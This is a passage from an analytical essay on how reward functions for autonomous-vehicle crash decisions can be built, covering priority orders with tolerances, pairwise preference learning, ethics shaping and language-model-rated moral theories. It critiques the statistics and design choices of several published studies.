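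The same problem arises with property. Suppose one manoeuvre carries a 5% risk of serious injury and €1,000 of damage, while another carries a 4.999% risk and €200,000 of damage. A lexicographic car chooses the second. This adds €199,000 of damage to lower the risk by 1 in 100,000, or almost €20 billion per injury avoided. No injury formula is accurate enough to show that the second manoeuvre is safer.

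Ranking death above injury can also hurt the person it is meant to protect. With Monfort and Mueller's lower risks for the pedestrian (0.5% for death and 11.5% for serious injury, instead of the example's 2% and 30%), the two manoeuvres carry the same risk of death and the car steers. But the risks are equal only because of rounding. If the pedestrian's risk of death were 0.49%, the car would hit her. That would lower the risk of death by 0.01 percentage points but raise the risk of serious injury by 6.5 points, from the occupant's 5% to the pedestrian's 11.5%, which amounts to 650 extra serious injuries for each death prevented.

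A deep Q-network that follows a priority order needs separate Q-values for each kind of harm, because a single total doesn't show how much each kind contributes. Its injury estimates for two manoeuvres will almost never be exactly equal, so in practice it would never compare property damage. A designer could approximate the order by giving injury one very large weight. If the differences in injury risk that matter are at least 0.01 percentage points and damage never exceeds €100,000, any weight above €1 billion per injury gives the same choices as the strict order. If risks can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, no finite weight is large enough. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) uses a related method, a scalarisation that combines several objectives into one, to optimise a strict order of rules with gradient methods.

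The practical remedy is a tolerance, a difference in risk so small that the car treats it as a tie. With a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points, the car in the earlier example would choose the manoeuvre with €1,000 of damage. But a tolerance still implies an exchange rate between injuries and money, and that rate changes with the amount at stake. The car would accept an extra injury risk of 0.1 points to save €1, which implies a value of no more than €1,000 per injury. It would also refuse an extra risk of 0.11 points to save €1 million, which implies a value of more than €900 million.

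Tolerances can even make the order inconsistent:

| Manoeuvre | Injury risk | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00% | €30,000 |
| B | 1.08% | €20,000 |
| C | 1.16% | €10,000 |

With a tolerance of 0.1 points, the car chooses B over A and C over B, because each pair counts as a tie on safety and the chosen manoeuvre is cheaper. But it chooses A over C, because A is safer by more than 0.1 points. The designer can avoid this cycle by keeping only the manoeuvres within 0.1 points of the safest one. That leaves A and B, so the car chooses B. If A weren't available, though, B and C would remain and the car would choose C. Adding A therefore changes whom or what the car hits, even though the car doesn't choose A.

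A priority order is still useful when the differences are large, as in the original parked-car example. It makes clear which harm comes first, and anyone can check whether the car followed it. For small differences, a weighted sum with a high, published value for injuries seems better, because it at least weighs injuries against other losses at the same rate in every crash.

### Learning from pairs of crashes

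People who can't say what an injury is worth can often say which of two crashes is worse. The standard way to turn such answers into a reward is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each outcome a score R and assumes that the probability of a person preferring A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

If two outcomes have equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers one to the other is 50%. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring outcome a probability of 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts a network until its scores predict the raters' answers as well as possible. If 80% of raters prefer hitting a parked car to hitting a pedestrian, the gap should be about 1.4. The scores can then serve as the reward for an ordinary agent.

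The scores measure how much raters agree, not how bad an outcome is. Suppose 99% of raters prefer a dented door to a wrecked car, and 80% prefer a crash that kills one person to a crash that kills two. The scores differ by 4.6 in the first pair and 1.4 in the second. An agent that maximised its average score would treat avoiding the wrecked car as more than three times as important as saving the second person. Asking raters to compare risks directly, such as a 1% risk of death against a wrecked car, would reduce this problem but bring back the difficulty that people's answers don't grow in proportion to the risk.

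*Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger, 2020) uses a formula of the same form to model choices like those in the Moral Machine surveys. The formula multiplies each feature of an outcome, such as the number of young people or whether the car has to swerve, by a moral weight and adds the results. The paper compares a neural network with a statistical model that assumes the weights are normally distributed across the population. The network predicted choices better when that assumption was wrong. Giving it eight answers from one person didn't noticeably improve its predictions for that person, so it had learned the views of the group.

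All the participants were simulated, and the researchers generated their choices with this same formula. The result shows that a network can recover a moral code from examples if people have one of this form, but not that they do. Cars in Germany are also not allowed to weight lives by some of the features, such as gender, age and social status.

### The Ethical Decision Head

*The Ethical Decision Head* applied the pairwise model to answers from only two real people, both from a college population and without formal training in ethics. They compared pairs of simulated trajectories, and a reward network learned from their choices. PPO then trained an agent on a reward made up of 70% learned score and 30% hand-written safety terms.

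The agent takes over only when braking can't prevent a collision, and it can stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. The data consist of 200 written scenarios, each turned into a list of 40 numbers. The researchers used 160 scenarios for training and 40 for testing. To measure accuracy, they labelled each scenario with the manoeuvre that causes the fewest pedestrian casualties.

After two million steps, the agent's choice matched the label in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). A program that always swerved left would match half of the 200 labels. With so few test scenarios, the agent's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 29% to 58%, so it might be slightly better than always swerving left or no better than choosing at random.

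When the researchers removed the human feedback and trained the agent directly on the environment's reward, it reached a peak accuracy of 90.3%. This suggests that the agent can learn to minimise casualties, but the figure isn't directly comparable with the final test result of 42.5%. It is the highest point of a training curve, and no number of correct answers out of 40 gives 90.3%.

The paper attributes this result to the raters rewarding self-sacrifice over saving the most lives, and to the agent faithfully learning that preference. It concludes that training on human feedback teaches ethics as people practise it rather than as philosophers define it.

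Two raters are too few to support a claim about people in general. Even if both clearly favoured self-sacrifice, the share of the population who agree with them could be as low as 16% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval). According to the paper's own limitations section, the finding applies only to these two raters.

The agent may not have learned what the two raters wanted. It swerved right but never left. A preference for self-sacrifice or for doing nothing would not obviously favour one side, unless the scenarios happened to put the self-sacrificing option on the right. Mirroring the test scenarios would show whether the agent simply had a fault. The labels also count only pedestrians, so a swerve that sacrificed the passenger to save pedestrians should have counted as correct. The learned score levelled off while the true results kept getting worse, which the researchers describe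 as overfitting to noise in the raters' answers. If so, the network didn't learn the raters' preference faithfully.

A second agent, meant to follow Kantian ethics, learned its task reliably. But staying on course was the correct answer in all 200 scenarios, so the paper treats this result only as a check that the training program worked.

Human feedback could still be a reasonable way to set a crash reward, but it would need many more raters and a record of how often they disagreed. The designers would also have to decide whether to follow the majority when its view conflicts with a principle such as equal protection for old people.

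### Copying what most people do

Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed using people's ordinary behaviour instead of their judgements. Their method, ethics shaping, assumes that most people behave ethically most of the time, whatever they are trying to do. It estimates how likely a person would be to take each action in a given state and compares this with the agent's own probabilities. The agent then receives an extra reward:

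- −c_n · D, if the agent is more likely than people to take the action and people almost never take it (their probability is below a threshold τ_n)
- +c_p · D, if the agent is less likely than people to take the action and people usually take it (their probability is above a threshold τ_p)
- 0 otherwise

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two sets of probabilities differ. The extra reward shrinks as the agent acts more like people. A designer with data on how people drive doesn't need to list every unethical action in advance.

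Wu and Lin tested this on a simulated five-lane road where the agent's car is faster than the other cars. In one task, the agent should avoid injured cats. In another, it should drive through the positions of elderly people trapped in traffic, which counts as rescuing them. The original reward covers only collisions and steady driving. With ethics shaping, the agent hit far fewer cats and rescued more people than without it, while having about as many collisions.

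A program that followed rules written by Wu and Lin generated the human data in these tests. In the task with the cats, the simulated people avoided cats first and other cars second, so the agent learned from a priority order that many drivers would reject. Real data on unavoidable crashes would have a different problem. Few people have been in such a crash, and those who have probably reacted by reflex. Their behaviour would show what drivers do in a panic, and Goodall had already warned that this may differ from what they think is right.

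### Five moral theories at once

*AMULED* (Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan, 2026) reuses the rescue task but replaces the human data with a language model. The agent is first trained on its main goal of avoiding collisions. The language model then rates each possible action between 0 and 1 from five moral viewpoints: consequentialist ethics (results), deontological ethics (duties and rules), virtue ethics, care ethics and social justice. A formula combines these ratings into a reward for further training, and a penalty keeps the agent from straying too far from its original policy.

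In one of their examples, a car can swerve away from a pedestrian and endanger its passengers, carry on, or brake hard. Swerving scores 0.8 under the consequentialist view, 0.9 under the care view and only 0.2 under the deontological view. The combined reward is 0.7 for swerving, 0.6 for braking hard and 0.3 for carrying on.

The formula comes from engineering, where it combines readings from several sensors and gives less influence to any that disagree with the others. This makes sense for a faulty thermometer, but a moral theory isn't faulty just because it is in the minority. The rule also gives more influence to theories that resemble each other. If the designers split consequentialism into two similar versions, these would agree with each other and gain influence without any new argument for them.

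Dubey and colleagues ran each version 50 times. The averages for the rescue task were:

| Training | Collisions | Lane changes | People rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main goal only | 1.0 | 16.2 | 5.9 |
| Hand-set reward for rescues | 12.5 | 167.1 | 19.1 |
| Simulated human feedback | 4.1 | 52.9 | 9.8 |
| Five theories, sensor formula | 2.0 | 54.2 | 13.6 |
| Five theories, simple average | 2.0 | 33.6 | 12.2 |
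| Consequentialist view alone | 8.7 | 11.9 | 6.9 |

The agent trained on all five theories rescued more people than the one trained on simulated human feedback and had half as many collisions. It rescued 29% fewer people than the agent with the hand-set reward, though the paper's text gives the gap as 2.4%. The hand-set reward gave 400 points for a rescue and 20 for staying in lane. Dubey and colleagues report only this one set of values, so a lower reward for rescues might have produced a similar balance.

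Here the sensor formula had little advantage over a simple average of the five ratings, which led to the same number of collisions, a similar number of rescues and fewer lane changes.

The consequentialist view did badly by its own standard, with more collisions than the main-goal agent and hardly more rescues. The likely cause is the language model rather than the theory. In another task, Dubey and colleagues found that the model, GPT-4o-mini, sometimes identified the right goal and then moved the wrong way. When they gave the same five theories to a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, collisions rose from 2.0 to 16.1. Newer models may reason better about space, but a designer would still have to test the model as carefully as the theories.

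Compared with the main-goal agent, the five-theory agent made 7.7 more rescues and had one more collision. Nobody stated this exchange rate between rescues and collisions beforehand, and it depends on the model, the formula and the strength of the penalty for straying. Dubey and colleagues recommend their method for routine, low-stakes tasks and want much more testing before anyone uses it for serious decisions, which would include crashes.

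### The value judgement left in each method

| Method | What the designer no longer sets | What somebody still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on average harm | The price of an injury | The highest acceptable average, and how to combine harm to different people |
| Maximum acceptable risk for each path | How much travel time can justify a high risk | The maximum, and the weights to use when every path exceeds it |
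| Strict priority order | All exchange rates | The order |
| Priority order with tolerances | Exchange rates for large differences in risk | How small a difference counts as a tie |
| Pairwise preferences | A weight for each harm | Who rates the crashes, and what to do when they disagree |
| Ethics shaping | A reward for each ethical action | Whose behaviour to copy, and the two thresholds and two scale factors |
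| Several moral theories | A single correct theory | Which theories to include, how much each counts, and how far they may change the original policy |
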